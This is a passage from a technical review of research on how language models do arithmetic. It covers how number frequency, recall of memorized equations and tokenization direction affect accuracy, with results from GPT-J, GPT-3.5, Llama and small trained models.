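If frequency depended only on a number's size, the most common tenth of GPT-J's first operands would be roughly 1 to 10, whose products with numbers up to 50 never exceed 500. The least common tenth would be 90 to 99, and about four fifths of their products have four digits. A model that made more mistakes in longer calculations would show a large accuracy gap between these two groups, even if frequency had no effect.

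Size cannot explain why GPT-J's accuracy on 23 and 24 differs by more than 20 points, though. For 48 of the 50 second operands, multiplying by 23 and by 24 gives products with the same number of digits. If the formula above holds for numbers this small, size should make 23 only about 6% more common than 24.

But the two numbers also differ in their divisors, since 23 is prime and 24 is divisible by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. Multiples of 24 are always even, which leaves five possible last digits instead of ten. They also tend to be the product of more pairs of numbers. Among the 5,000 problems in the test, ten have the answer 432 (24 × 18) and five have the answer 414 (23 × 18). A model could therefore do better with 24 because of its divisors, its frequency, or both.

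Comparing many neighbouring numbers would separate these explanations better. Dorogovtsev and colleagues found that the page counts of non-round numbers of similar size typically vary by about 10%, though a few numbers stand out much more. On average, 777 appeared on 1.65 times as many pages as its non-round neighbours. If a model did better with numbers like 777 than with their neighbours, size and roundness could not explain the difference. McCoy and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their counting test, but nobody appears to have made it for operands.

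Because GPT-J uses BPE, frequency also affects how its tokenizer splits a number. This probably matters more for the answers than for the operands, since the answers can be as large as 4,950 and many take several tokens.

The correlation may not hold for every kind of model. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested *embedding models*, which turn a text into a vector for uses such as search, and found no clear, consistent advantage for common numbers. This is only weak evidence against the GPT-J result. The study estimated how common numbers were from the length of each token's vector, which tends to be shorter for common tokens, instead of counting numbers in a training text. It also compared the more common half with the rarer half, which would hide a difference that appears only at the extremes.

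### Why a rule can depend on frequency

In a network, any method of arithmetic will make more mistakes with rare numbers if the vectors for them are inaccurate, so an algorithm's accuracy can depend on frequency. It doesn't in column multiplication on paper, where the digits of rare and common numbers are equally legible.

To avoid this problem, Razeghi and colleagues chose their operands from the 200 most common numbers in the Pile, which they expected GPT-J to represent reliably. But nobody has established how many occurrences are enough for accurate multiplication, so the rarer of these numbers may still have poor vectors even though they occur millions of times.

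An experiment by Hong and colleagues shows that ordinary text can affect arithmetic in this way. In one version of their helix training, they applied the extra loss term only to numbers in web text, not to those in addition problems. Addition accuracy, averaged over training, still rose by 13.0 points in a model with 53 million parameters and by 43.5 points in one with 190 million. The models had seen no additional sums, and they improved because they had better vectors for the numbers. The experiment placed those vectors on a helix rather than showing the models the numbers more often, so we can't infer from it how much of GPT-J's gap has this cause.

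The frequency of answers can also matter to a model that follows rules. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small networks to find the largest number that divides two others, such as 40 for 160 and 120. The inputs went up to a million, so there were a trillion possible pairs, too many for the networks to have stored. When numbers were written in base 10, the best network learned only 13 of the divisors up to 100, namely 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and other products of 2s and 5s. For any pair, it answered with the largest of these that divided both numbers. It answered 5 when the correct answer was 15, for example, and 1 when the correct answer was 7. The network was so consistent that Charton could predict almost all its answers, right or wrong.

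Frequency still had a strong effect on what these networks learned. The probability that two random numbers have the greatest common divisor *k* is

6 / (π²*k*²)

which is 61% for *k* = 1 but only 0.6% for *k* = 10. The networks learned the rare divisors late. When Charton made 5% of the training examples have evenly distributed answers, one network learned to recognize 27 divisors in 175 rounds of training instead of 660. Partway through training, a network like this would do much better on common answers than on rare ones, although it was applying a rule to all of them. An algorithm that a network has fully learned may be indifferent to frequency, but the network can take a long time to get there.

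### Three ways to count

Researchers can count how often an operand appears, how often it appears near the answer, or how often the whole equation appears. The three accounts make different predictions about these counts.

| Account | Operand | Operand near the answer | Whole equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Matters only because common numbers appear in more equations | Matters as a rough measure of how often the equation appears | Decides whether the model knows the answer |
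| Heuristics | Matters because the model has had more practice with rules for common numbers | Matters if some rules favour common answers | Adds little |
| Structured computation | Matters if the vectors for rare numbers are inaccurate | Matters if the model favours common answers | Adds little |

Counting whole equations would therefore separate recall from the other two accounts most clearly, but Razeghi and colleagues reported gaps only for looser counts. For ordinary multiplication, the gap was largest when they counted how often the first operand appeared near the answer. This fits recall, but part of it may come from how they ranked the problems. When they ranked first operands, each number's accuracy was an average over fifty problems, both easy and hard. Ranking pairs of an operand and an answer allowed problems with the same first operand to fall into different groups. The top group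 could then contain mostly easy problems such as 2 × 3 = 6, because 2 and 6 often appear close together. This would widen the gap for any model that is more accurate on small numbers.

The time conversions fit the recall prediction less well. With sixteen solved examples, GPT-J's gap for minutes to seconds fell from 82.7 to 48.5 points when the researchers counted only cases where the answer was also nearby. The gap also fell from 80.1 to 62.5 points for hours to minutes and from 62.8 to 54.8 for days to hours, but it rose for weeks to days and for years to months. These differences are rough because each conversion had at most 100 problems, so a tenth is at most ten problems. Still, if the model had stored the conversions together with their answers, the gap should have grown each time.

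### Searching for the equations themselves

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, argues against recall on the grounds that few of its test problems appeared in the model's training text. A search of that text for the three-digit problems, written as in "347 + 231 =" or "347 plus 231", found 17 of 2,000 additions (0.8%) and 2 of 2,000 subtractions (0.1%), although GPT-3 usually answered three-digit problems correctly. The search would have missed sums set out in columns or tables, but even ten times as many matches would cover less than 9% of the additions.

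GPT-3 seems to have recalled some famous sums. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that it correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. It gave the same answer when the second number was 8765432, though the correct answer is 21111110. The study suggests that GPT-3 could not calculate and remembered examples from the internet, including the smaller sums it got right. Recall is unlikely to explain the smaller sums, because GPT-3's developers found so few of them when they searched the training data. It is more likely for the famous sum, which people often write down as a curiosity.

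In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton describes a more recent search of Olmo 3's post-training data, which developers use after the main training to turn a text predictor into an assistant. He searched about 2.6 million records for 98 different two-digit additions, 98 four-digit additions and 98 six-digit additions. He found 76 of the two-digit additions, one of the four-digit additions (9999 + 1 = 10000) and none of the six-digit additions.

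Three successive versions of Olmo 3 correctly answered nearly all of the two-digit additions and 60% to 73% of the six-digit ones. These figures combine direct answers with answers that followed written working, and exclude unfinished responses. A model that could only recall whole equations should have got almost none of the six-digit additions right, unless they were in its main training text. Accuracy and overlap both fall as the numbers get longer, as the recall account predicts, but longer sums are harder for any method.

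Dalton did not search that text, but it can contain only a fraction of all six-digit sums. There are about 810 billion of them, counting 123456 + 654321 and 654321 + 123456 separately. Writing each one once with three-digit tokens would take more than six trillion tokens. The main training text could easily contain all 8,100 two-digit sums, so recall remains possible for them.

Dalton also designed a test that compares each equation with others that have the same answer and the same carries. For example, 341 + 237 could replace 347 + 231. A model that had stored the original should do better on it than on the replacement, while a model that added column by column should do equally well on both. The test has limited power with these equations because the models make too few mistakes at two digits to show much difference, and at six digits their training data probably contained neither version.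 It would be more informative for famous but difficult sums, such as the one GPT-3 answered correctly.

### Facts and calculations

A model has to recall capital cities, as it does birthdays. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how such recall depends on frequency in OLMo-7B. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. After 400,000 training steps, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. In Russian, the model correctly recalled almost every fact that had more than 1,000 such documents.

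Liu and colleagues also tried to use the document count alone to predict which facts the model knew. For English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which gave the right prediction for 82% of the facts. That is only slightly better than predicting success every time, because the model knew about 80% of the English facts.

These counts are not comparable with the operand counts for GPT-J. Even GPT-J's rarer operands occur far more often than the facts that OLMo reliably knew, but GPT-J got many of their products wrong. Recall could still explain these errors if the full equations are rare even though their operands are common. To test this, researchers could plot accuracy against the number of documents that contain both operands and the answer. If accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% as this number grew, arithmetic would look like factual recall. If the model were often right about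 problems that appeared in no document, it would have to be using something other than recall.

Such counts are now practical. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used a search tool called infini-gram to count numbers in Dolma, the 3-trillion-token collection used to train OLMo-7B. It tested whether models assign probabilities that match the numbers in a prompt. When one number in the prompt was much more common in Dolma than another, models with only basic training gave less accurate probabilities, while models further trained to follow instructions gave more accurate ones.

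Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared facts and calculations directly by asking which training documents a model's answers depended on. The exact way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and check whether the answer becomes less likely. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an *influence function*. For a model with only one weight, it is

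influence = −(slope of *f*) × (slope of the document's loss) / curvature

where *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and the curvature is that of the training loss. Suppose that increasing the weight by one unit would raise *f* by 3 and lower the document's loss by 2, and that the curvature is 4. The influence is −3 × (−2) / 4 = 1.5. It is positive, so training on this document made the answer more likely. In a real model, the slopes are vectors with an entry for each weight and the curvature is an enormous matrix, which the researchers had to approximate.

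Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

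For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of at least one step in documents outside the top 500, so the answers were not simply missing from the documents. Documents that influenced one question also tended to influence others of the same type, even though the numbers were different. For questions about the slope of a line, many of these documents contained the formula or code for it.

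This is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure for slopes, but weaker evidence that they had learned one for simple arithmetic. A result such as 7 − 4 = 3 must appear in so many documents that a model that had memorized it would depend very little on any one of them. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on documents too rare to appear in their sample, though they think this unlikely for such easy calculations. Because the models wrote out their working, each step was much easier than the two-digit multiplications that GPT-J had to answer directly.

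### How many examples a small model needs

Researchers can choose exactly which problems to include when they train a small model only on arithmetic. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) used addition modulo 59, in which sums start again from 0 after 58, so that 58 + 3 = 2. A two-layer network had to train on about a quarter of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, or about 15 partners for each number, before it could solve the rest. In their main experiment, the researchers withheld about 30% of the pairs from training, and the network solved 99.4% of the test problems that used them. It used the same kind of periodic code that other researchers found in GPT-J.

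The variety of examples seems to matter more than the number of repetitions. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) varied how many different integers from 1 to 10,000 a model saw in training. After 40,000 steps, accuracy was 36% with 1,000 integers and 93% with 2,000. With 5,000 integers, accuracy passed 90% after 4,000 steps. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

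This suggests another explanation for GPT-J's frequency gap. A common number probably appears in more calculations than a rare one, and in a greater variety of them. That variety could help a model learn a method that also works for calculations it hasn't seen.

Small models can also fail to generalize after seeing almost every problem. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four models on all additions and subtractions of two single digits except the four that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model had about 1,460 parameters and solved the missing problems in all 40 attempts. The three larger models, which ranged from 5,260 parameters to 10.6 million, solved every other problem but never the missing ones, as pure recall would predict.

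Barron and White conclude that larger models don't learn the rule because they have enough room to memorize. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the network that Exoo and colleagues trained was larger than two of the three models that failed. That network had seen over 2,400 different pairs, whereas Barron and White's models saw only 196 training examples, repeated thousands of times. A language model sees far more variety than this, although perhaps not for every number.

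Barron and White also tested the smallest model on problems with numbers up to 19, leaving out those with only single digits. It got none of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. These results don't show that it had recalled its earlier answers, because four of those were to problems it had never seen. It had also never seen a two-digit operand, and even a perfect method for adding single digits would not have covered those.

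### Changing the frequencies

In Charton's experiments on greatest common divisors, accuracy on large numbers improved when they became rarer in training, so it did not simply follow how often the model had seen a number. When every number up to a million was equally likely in training, 90% of the operands were above 100,000. Making numbers of each length equally common reduced that share to about 17%. On a test that still used mostly large numbers, accuracy with decimal digits rose from 84.7% to 97.6%, and the number of divisors up to 100 that the network could recognize rose from 13 to 48.

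Charton's explanation is that a network can memorize the easy cases and use them to learn the hard ones. If language models learn arithmetic in a similar way, memorizing answers is a stage in learning rules, and practice with small, common numbers could also improve a model's answers for large, rare ones. But Charton did not report accuracy for individual operands, so the experiment does not show whether common numbers kept an advantage over rare ones of similar size.

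Rare problems can also be hard for reasons other than their rarity. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) examined models that predict the *Collatz sequence*, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. The difficult inputs include numbers whose binary form ends in a long run of 1s. These are rare, because each additional 1 halves the share of numbers that qualify. When the researchers made them much more common in the training data, accuracy stayed the same or fell. GPT-J's rare operands might also be difficult in themselves, in which case seeing them more often would not help much.

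Nobody appears to have changed how often particular operands occur in a language model's training text and then measured its arithmetic. Such an experiment would need pairs of numbers that are similar in size, divisors and tokenization, such as 43 and 47, which are both prime. One copy of a model would train on text in which 43 is common and 47 is rare, and a second copy on text with those frequencies reversed. Hong and colleagues already train small models from scratch on web text with a known share of addition problems, so their set-up could be adapted.

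Researchers would have to vary ordinary mentions of a number separately from solved problems that use it. Suppose they added 43 only to ordinary prose, as an age or a page number. If the model then got better at multiplying by 43, the likely reason would be a more accurate vector for 43, since those passages contain no answers to recall. If only solved problems helped, the researchers could check which answers improved. A model that had seen 43 × 12 many times and improved only on that problem would be recalling the answer. If it also improved on 43 × 17, which it had never seen, it would have learned something more general about multiplying by 43.

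## What errors under left-to-right chunking reveal

Researchers have to retrain a model to change how often a number appears in its training text, but they can change how a trained model splits a number just by adding commas. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 normally split numbers into chunks from the left, and commas between the thousands make them split from the right instead. Column addition is equally hard either way, but Singh and Strouse found that both models added much more accurately with the commas.

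### The same sums with and without commas

Singh and Strouse used operands of seven to nine digits, which take three number tokens in either format. They generated ten random sums for each of the nine combinations of lengths, 90 in all, and put one to eight solved examples in the prompt. They used commas to control the chunking because OpenAI's interface accepts only text, so outsiders can't choose the tokens directly.

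With eight examples, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. GPT-3.5 therefore missed 22 of the 90 sums without commas and two with them. With one example, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 68.5% to 95.6%.

Take their example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. If the tokenizer cuts from the right, the model can add the chunks in pairs:

080 + 456 = 536

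302 + 529 = 831

8 + 3 = 11

Each result is one token of the answer, 11|831|536. If a pair added up to 1,000 or more, the model would carry 1 to the next pair on the left, as in column addition with digits.

If the tokenizer cuts from the left, the pairs are different:

830 + 352 = 1182

208 + 945 = 1153

0 + 6 = 6

The middle pair carries a 1, which turns 1182 into 1183. The first output token holds only the first three of these digits, 118, so the 3 moves into the second token. That token, 315, combines the 3 with the first two digits of 153. The last token, 36, combines the last digit of 153 with the 6.

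The left-hand cut causes no such trouble when the answer is as long as the operands. In 4302080 + 3529456 = 7831536, the tokens are

430|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 783|153|6

and each token of the answer is again the sum of the two chunks above it, apart from carries.

### Are the chunks responsible?

GPT-3.5 did about as well when Singh and Strouse replaced the commas in numbers with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or # (as in 8#302#080). Few documents write numbers with a #, so this result suggests that commas don't help simply because models have seen so many of them. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that large training collections often contain numbers with commas between the thousands, and far fewer with other separators, such as apostrophes.

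Commas also add tokens, and every extra token lets the model do more computation. To test whether this explained the improvement, Singh and Strouse placed the separators so that they preserved the left-to-right chunks, as in 830,208,0. This used as many tokens as the normal commas but didn't bring the same improvement. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't either, though they lengthened the eight-example prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, compared with 247 for the version with commas.

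The misplaced separators were an imperfect control because the unusual format may have caused errors unrelated to computation. GPT-3.5 was often less accurate with them than with no separators, and it sometimes added zeros to the end of a number, as if to complete the last group.

With an open model, researchers can change the tokens without changing the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which normally groups digits in threes from the left. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. The text and the number of tokens were the same in both cases, so neither familiar commas nor extra computation can explain the gain.

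### The fourth digit

Singh and Strouse noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to fail when the answer was longer than both operands, so they tested it on 1,300 new sums. When the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got 93.8% right on the 900 sums whose answer was as long as the longer operand. On the other 400, where a final carry made the answer longer than both operands, it got 8.25% right. With commas, it missed only 25 of the 1,300.

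Errors on sums whose answer is longer than both operands explain most of the original gap. If the numbers of each length were evenly distributed, about 21 of the original 90 sums were of this kind. Getting 92% of those wrong would account for 19 of GPT-3.5's 22 errors.

In all but two of the errors in the 400 sums, the model got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and sometimes got later digits wrong too. The other two answers were invalid or had the wrong length. In 11831536, the fourth digit is the 3 at the end of 1183, which falls into the next chunk.

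OpenAI's interface also returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. From these, Singh and Strouse estimated how uncertain the model was, using the *entropy*

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all tokens. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 2.30 if it divides its probability evenly among ten tokens. For the second output token, the lower bound on the entropy averaged 2.07 when GPT-3.5 got the sum wrong and 2.06 when it got it right, so even the right answers were probably lucky guesses. In about half of the errors, the correct token was among the five most likely, as one would expect from a random choice among ten. Singh and Strouse suggest that the model knew the last two digits of the token and guessed the first. In the example, it would be choosing among 015, 115, 215 and so on up to 915.

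Leaving aside the sums with longer answers, GPT-3.5 was about equally accurate however many carries a problem needed. But its errors usually involved a carry. Of the 81 errors that remained across both formats, 77 were off by one, and 75 of those were in the last digit of an output token. An example would be writing 302 + 529 as 832 instead of 831, by adding a carry from the next chunk when there was none. *The Lookahead Limitation* found a similar weakness at token boundaries in Llama 3.

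Singh and Strouse also looked for the frequency effect that Razeghi and colleagues had found in GPT-J. They couldn't count numbers in OpenAI's training text, so they used the order in which BPE had created the tokens as a rough guide to their frequency. Without commas, 56% of GPT-3.5's errors replaced the right token with a more common one, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the model guessed the fourth digit, it chose the most common of the ten candidates about 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A preference for common tokens may have influenced some guesses, but it doesn't explain why the model had to guess. The check covered only the answer's tokens, so it doesn't show whether rare operands were harder.

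### Rewriting the problem first

GPT-3.5 can move the chunk boundaries by rewriting the problem with commas. Singh and Strouse gave it solved examples that repeated each addition problem with commas before giving the answer. It then did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. When the examples had commas only in the answer, it improved much less.

The model therefore needs the operands chunked from the right before it starts on the answer, and it does not reliably regroup them within a forward pass. This limits what we can conclude from Baeumel and colleagues' argument that output tokens define the task a model learns, because once a model is trained, better output tokens are not enough if the input tokens stay the same.

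Two later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. The effect was smaller in GPT-4 and shrank further between its March and June 2023 versions, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse presume that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, and conclude that larger models are better at overcoming the effects of left-to-right chunking. The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models and may have trained them differently.

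### Later tests of direction

In *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, Buckley (2024) repeated the comma test on a wider range of models, giving each one 300 sums with operands between one million and one billion.

| Model | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 100% |
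| GPT-4o | 94% | 98.3% |

GPT-3.5's score of 50.3% fits the earlier error analysis well. If Buckley drew the operands evenly from this range, about half of the answers were longer than both operands. Accuracies of 8.25% on those and 93.8% on the rest would give 51% overall.

Commas may also help in other ways. Claude 2.1 used BPE without a digit rule, so commas made its chunks regular as well as aligned. Buckley lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as grouping digits in threes from the left, but Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that its successor, Gemini 2.5, tokenizes each digit separately. If Gemini 1.5 did too, its eight-point improvement can't have come from moving chunk boundaries.

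Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* switched Llama 3 8B to right-to-left chunking without retraining it. Average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%, but accuracy on subtraction, multiplication and division did not change significantly. For sums with a final carry, right-to-left chunking did better when the number of digits was not a multiple of three, and slightly worse when it was.

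Alignment alone doesn't predict that last result. In 999 + 111 = 1110, each operand is a single token either way, and only the answer is split differently: 111|0 left to right and 1|110 right to left. The right-to-left split lines up better with the operands, because it separates the carried 1 from the other three digits. Perhaps Llama did slightly better with the left-to-right split because it was trained on so many answers split that way.

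Singh and Strouse had called for an experiment that trains the same architecture on the same data with different number tokens. Hugging Face came close to this with models of about 1.45 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 120 billion tokens. The model with right-hand chunks did better than the one with left-hand chunks by two to four percentage points on problems with one to five digits. (A model with single-digit tokens beat both on the longer problems.)

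These gains are weak evidence for alignment. Whole numbers of up to three digits have the same tokens under both schemes, yet the gains on them were at least as large as on longer numbers. On four- and five-digit problems, where the schemes differ, neither model got more than 6% right.

The evidence that alignment matters in general is better. *Number Cookbook* (2024) trained small models from scratch on numbers either padded with leading zeros or written backwards. Both formats improved addition, and combining them helped no more than either alone. The study concludes that both work mainly by helping the model line up the digits. Writing numbers backwards also lets a model calculate carries in order, but this seemed to matter little.

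Some changes to number tokenization fail on a model that is already trained. *Number Cookbook* further trained Llama 3.1 8B with new number formats and tokenization, and performance dropped substantially. When Hugging Face switched Llama 3 to single-digit tokens, the model failed after a few digits. Chunking from the right is a smaller change because it uses the same three-digit tokens, and the model has already seen these groups in numbers with commas.

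A model's existing tokens can also make it harder to align numbers from the right. *IGC* (2025) built a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, and a version that aligned numbers from the right often failed to learn. Llama chunks digits from the left, so the fourth digit from the left is always in the second token, but the thousands digit's token depends on the number's length. The result shows that tokens chunked from the left can be hard to convert to right alignment, but it doesn't show how well the calculator would have learned if Llama had read numbers chunked from the right from the start.

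### Whole-token shifts in the models of 2025

Bie and colleagues' study of long additions shows that newer models also have trouble lining numbers up, though it didn't vary the direction of the chunks. They counted an error as a *misalignment* if at least the first six digits of the answer matched the sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but an answer that began with 567900 would count as a misalignment, because 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments.

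The size of the shift usually matched the size of the model's tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which have three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini 2.5 models and Gemma 3, which have single-digit tokens, usually shifted it by one. This suggests that the models line up tokens rather than decimal places and sometimes pick the neighbouring token by mistake. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because they have three times as many tokens to line up.

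GPT-5 was also significantly more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three. This must have a different cause from the similar effect that Singh and Strouse found. Both operands had the same length in these tests, so left-to-right chunking misaligned the answer with the operands whenever a final carry added a digit. That happens in about 60% of sums whether the operands have 60, 61 or 62 digits. Bie and colleagues' explanation is the shorter token at the end of a number whose length is not a multiple of three. Another possibility is that a 60-digit number has the same chunks whether it is split from the left or the right, so they match the comma-separated groups in GPT-5's training data.

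There seems to be no published comma test of GPT-5 or its successors. The small improvement in GPT-4o suggests that chunking direction now matters less for numbers of seven to nine digits, but it could still matter for much longer ones.

### Which developers have changed direction

Anthropic may have been the first large developer to switch to chunking digits from the right. Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy 1000 and limited how many tokens it could write. With a limit of two it wrote 1, and with a limit of three it wrote 1000, so the number seemed to consist of an unknown opening token followed by 1 and 000. Chunking from the left would have produced 100 first. Without commas, Claude 3 Haiku got 99% of Buckley's sums right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all of them. Buckley attributes this accuracy to the chunking direction, but these models also differed from their competitors in training. However,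 *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* reverse-engineered Claude's chunking rule and found that it works from the left, so either Anthropic has changed direction again or one of the two inferences is wrong.

Trinity Large is the clearest case of a model adopting right-to-left chunking, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. Other models have kept left-to-right chunking, including Motif 3, according to its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026).

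Developers have few ways to test a choice of number chunking before training a model. Meister devised a score for how closely a tokenizer's cuts match groups of three digits counted from the right. In 1234567, those cuts come after the 1 and the 4, so a tokenizer that cuts only there scores 1, and one that groups from the left scores 0. A single-digit tokenizer scores 0.5 because it makes both of those cuts and four others. In models with 1.27 billion parameters, the score correlated with some measures of language and code, but these correlations largely reflected which algorithm had built the vocabulary. The measures did not include bare arithmetic.

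*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* compared BPE with three alternatives, one of which controlled how the model groups digits. None beat BPE on arithmetic and general language ability combined. In *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, Chetverina (2026) proposes grouping digits from the right and labelling the groups by magnitude, so that 1234567 becomes 1m 234k 567, but leaves the experiments to future work.

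### A faulty procedure or no general procedure

Singh and Strouse take the fourth-digit error as a sign that GPT-3.5 follows some algorithm. Cognitive scientists often reason this way about people, since a person who always makes a mistake at the same step is probably following a procedure. If the model had answered by loosely matching each problem to similar ones from its training text, its errors should have been more scattered. It also can't have recalled the sums, because there are 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, and GPT-3.5 added random numbers of this size almost perfectly when they had commas.

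A critic can reply that a procedure that fails when the chunks shift was never a general method of addition, because column addition does not depend on how the digits are grouped. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 8.25% when the answer became one digit longer, which is hard to reconcile with an algorithm in the strict sense. Bie and colleagues similarly conclude that newer models have not found reliable ways to add.

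Both sides can be right, because a procedure can be systematic without being general. It is harder to say how much of a procedure GPT-3.5 had. It might only have learned to add pairs of three-digit tokens, using heuristics or stored results for each pair, and to write the results side by side. That would explain why it did well when the chunks lined up and badly when they didn't.

But GPT-3.5 could do more than this. In 600 of the 1,300 sums, the operands had different lengths and the answer was as long as the longer one. An example is 45302080 + 3529456 = 48831536:

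453|020|80 + 352|945|6 = 488|315|36

Here the second token of the answer is 020 + 294 + 1 = 315, and the model has to assemble 294 from the last digit of 352 and the first two digits of 945. The model made 56 errors on all the sums whose answer was no longer than the longer operand. Even if all 56 were among these 600 sums, it got more than 90% of them right, so it could regroup one operand's digits to line up with the other's.

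The second token of 8302080 + 3529456 is also 315, and it comes from the same calculation, 020 + 294 + 1. But the model now has to regroup both operands, because 020 is split between 830 and 208. The final carry makes the answer one digit longer than the operands, which shifts its chunk boundaries by one digit relative to theirs, and the model must account for that shift. GPT-3.5 seems to have been unable to do this reliably.

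Researchers could predict where the model would go wrong, but its choice of digit was nearly random. This also suggests a missing step rather than a wrong one, because a fixed rule that ignored the shift would produce predictable errors, such as 153 instead of 315. The error pattern counts against recall of whole sums, but it doesn't show whether the model uses heuristics with a gap or a structured computation that lacks one part.

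Looking inside an open model could help explain the fourth-digit error. Llama 3 8B also adds more accurately when digits are chunked from the right, so researchers could first check whether it makes the same error. If it does, they could train a probe to look for the missing digit while the model writes the second token. If the probe finds the digit, such as the 3 in 1183, and strengthening that signal corrects the answer, then the model added correctly but failed to put the digit in its place. If the digit is absent, the model never calculated it for that position.

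To test how general the missing step is, researchers could train the model on pairs of seven-digit numbers whose sum has eight digits, then test it on pairs of ten-digit numbers whose sum has eleven. If the model also improved on the longer sums, it would have added one step to a procedure it already applied to numbers of any length. If it improved only on the seven-digit sums, it would probably be relying on separate rules for each length.

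## Why single digits are easier to learn than three-digit tokens

Chunking digits from the right lines up the tokens in a sum, but models still learn arithmetic more slowly with three-digit tokens than with single digits. *Number Cookbook* compared one-, two- and three-digit tokens in models trained from scratch, each on a single task. It chunked the digits from the right, so misplaced chunk boundaries can't explain the results. A model with 900 million parameters did best with single digits and poorly with three-digit tokens when adding whole numbers, adding decimals and multiplying, all with numbers of up to eight digits. Single digits also worked much better on numbers longer than any in the training data. Longer tokens worked better in larger models, but even at 3 billion parameters they were no better than single digits.

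In 2024, researchers tested a wider range of model sizes, using Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated tokenization as a choice of base. With three-digit tokens, 8|302|080 has three "digits" in base 1,000, each with a thousand possible values. Models trained from scratch needed less data in base 10 than in base 100 or base 1,000, but the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models.

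### The same training with different tokens

Kreitner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on harder problems, with numbers up to 15 significant digits. They trained models with 117 million parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and six numerical tasks. They also tested their own format, *BitTokens*, which represents any number as a single token built from the 64 bits a computer uses to store it.

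| Number format | Addition correct | Multiplication correct | Division correct | Tokens read + written per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit tokens | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 21.2 + 10.3 |
| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 32.0 + 17.7 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 5.9 + 2.0 |

Models are more accurate with single digits than with three-digit tokens, but they need more forward passes to write an answer. An average product took about 18 passes with single digits and 10 with three-digit tokens. Using more tokens per example also means that a fixed training budget covers fewer examples. In a separate experiment, each model trained on one task for 10 billion tokens, which at these average lengths is enough for roughly 200 million multiplications in single digits or 320 million in three-digit tokens. The three-digit model still did much worse, even though its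 budget allowed for more examples.

For that experiment, Kreitner and colleagues reported a score based on relative error:

score = min(1, −log₁₀(error) / 15), where error = |answer − truth| / (|answer| + |truth|).

The score is roughly the share of 15 leading digits that come before the first mistake, so an error of one part in a million scores 6/15 = 0.4. On multiplication alone, single-digit tokens scored 0.964 and three-digit tokens 0.564.

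The size of this advantage depends on the order of the training problems. In the mixed training, Kreitner and colleagues gave the models easy multiplications before hard ones. When the problems came in no particular order, the multiplication score fell from 0.893 to 0.484 with single digits and from 0.450 to 0.339 with three-digit tokens, so most of the advantage disappeared.

On one task, finding the mean of two to five numbers, both conventional formats clearly beat BitTokens. Three-digit tokens scored 0.976, single digits 0.965 and BitTokens 0.534. Kreitner and colleagues think this is because a model with several output tokens can work out the answer over several passes, whereas with BitTokens it must add the numbers and divide the total in one pass. If only the number of passes mattered, though, single digits should have beaten three-digit tokens on this task too.

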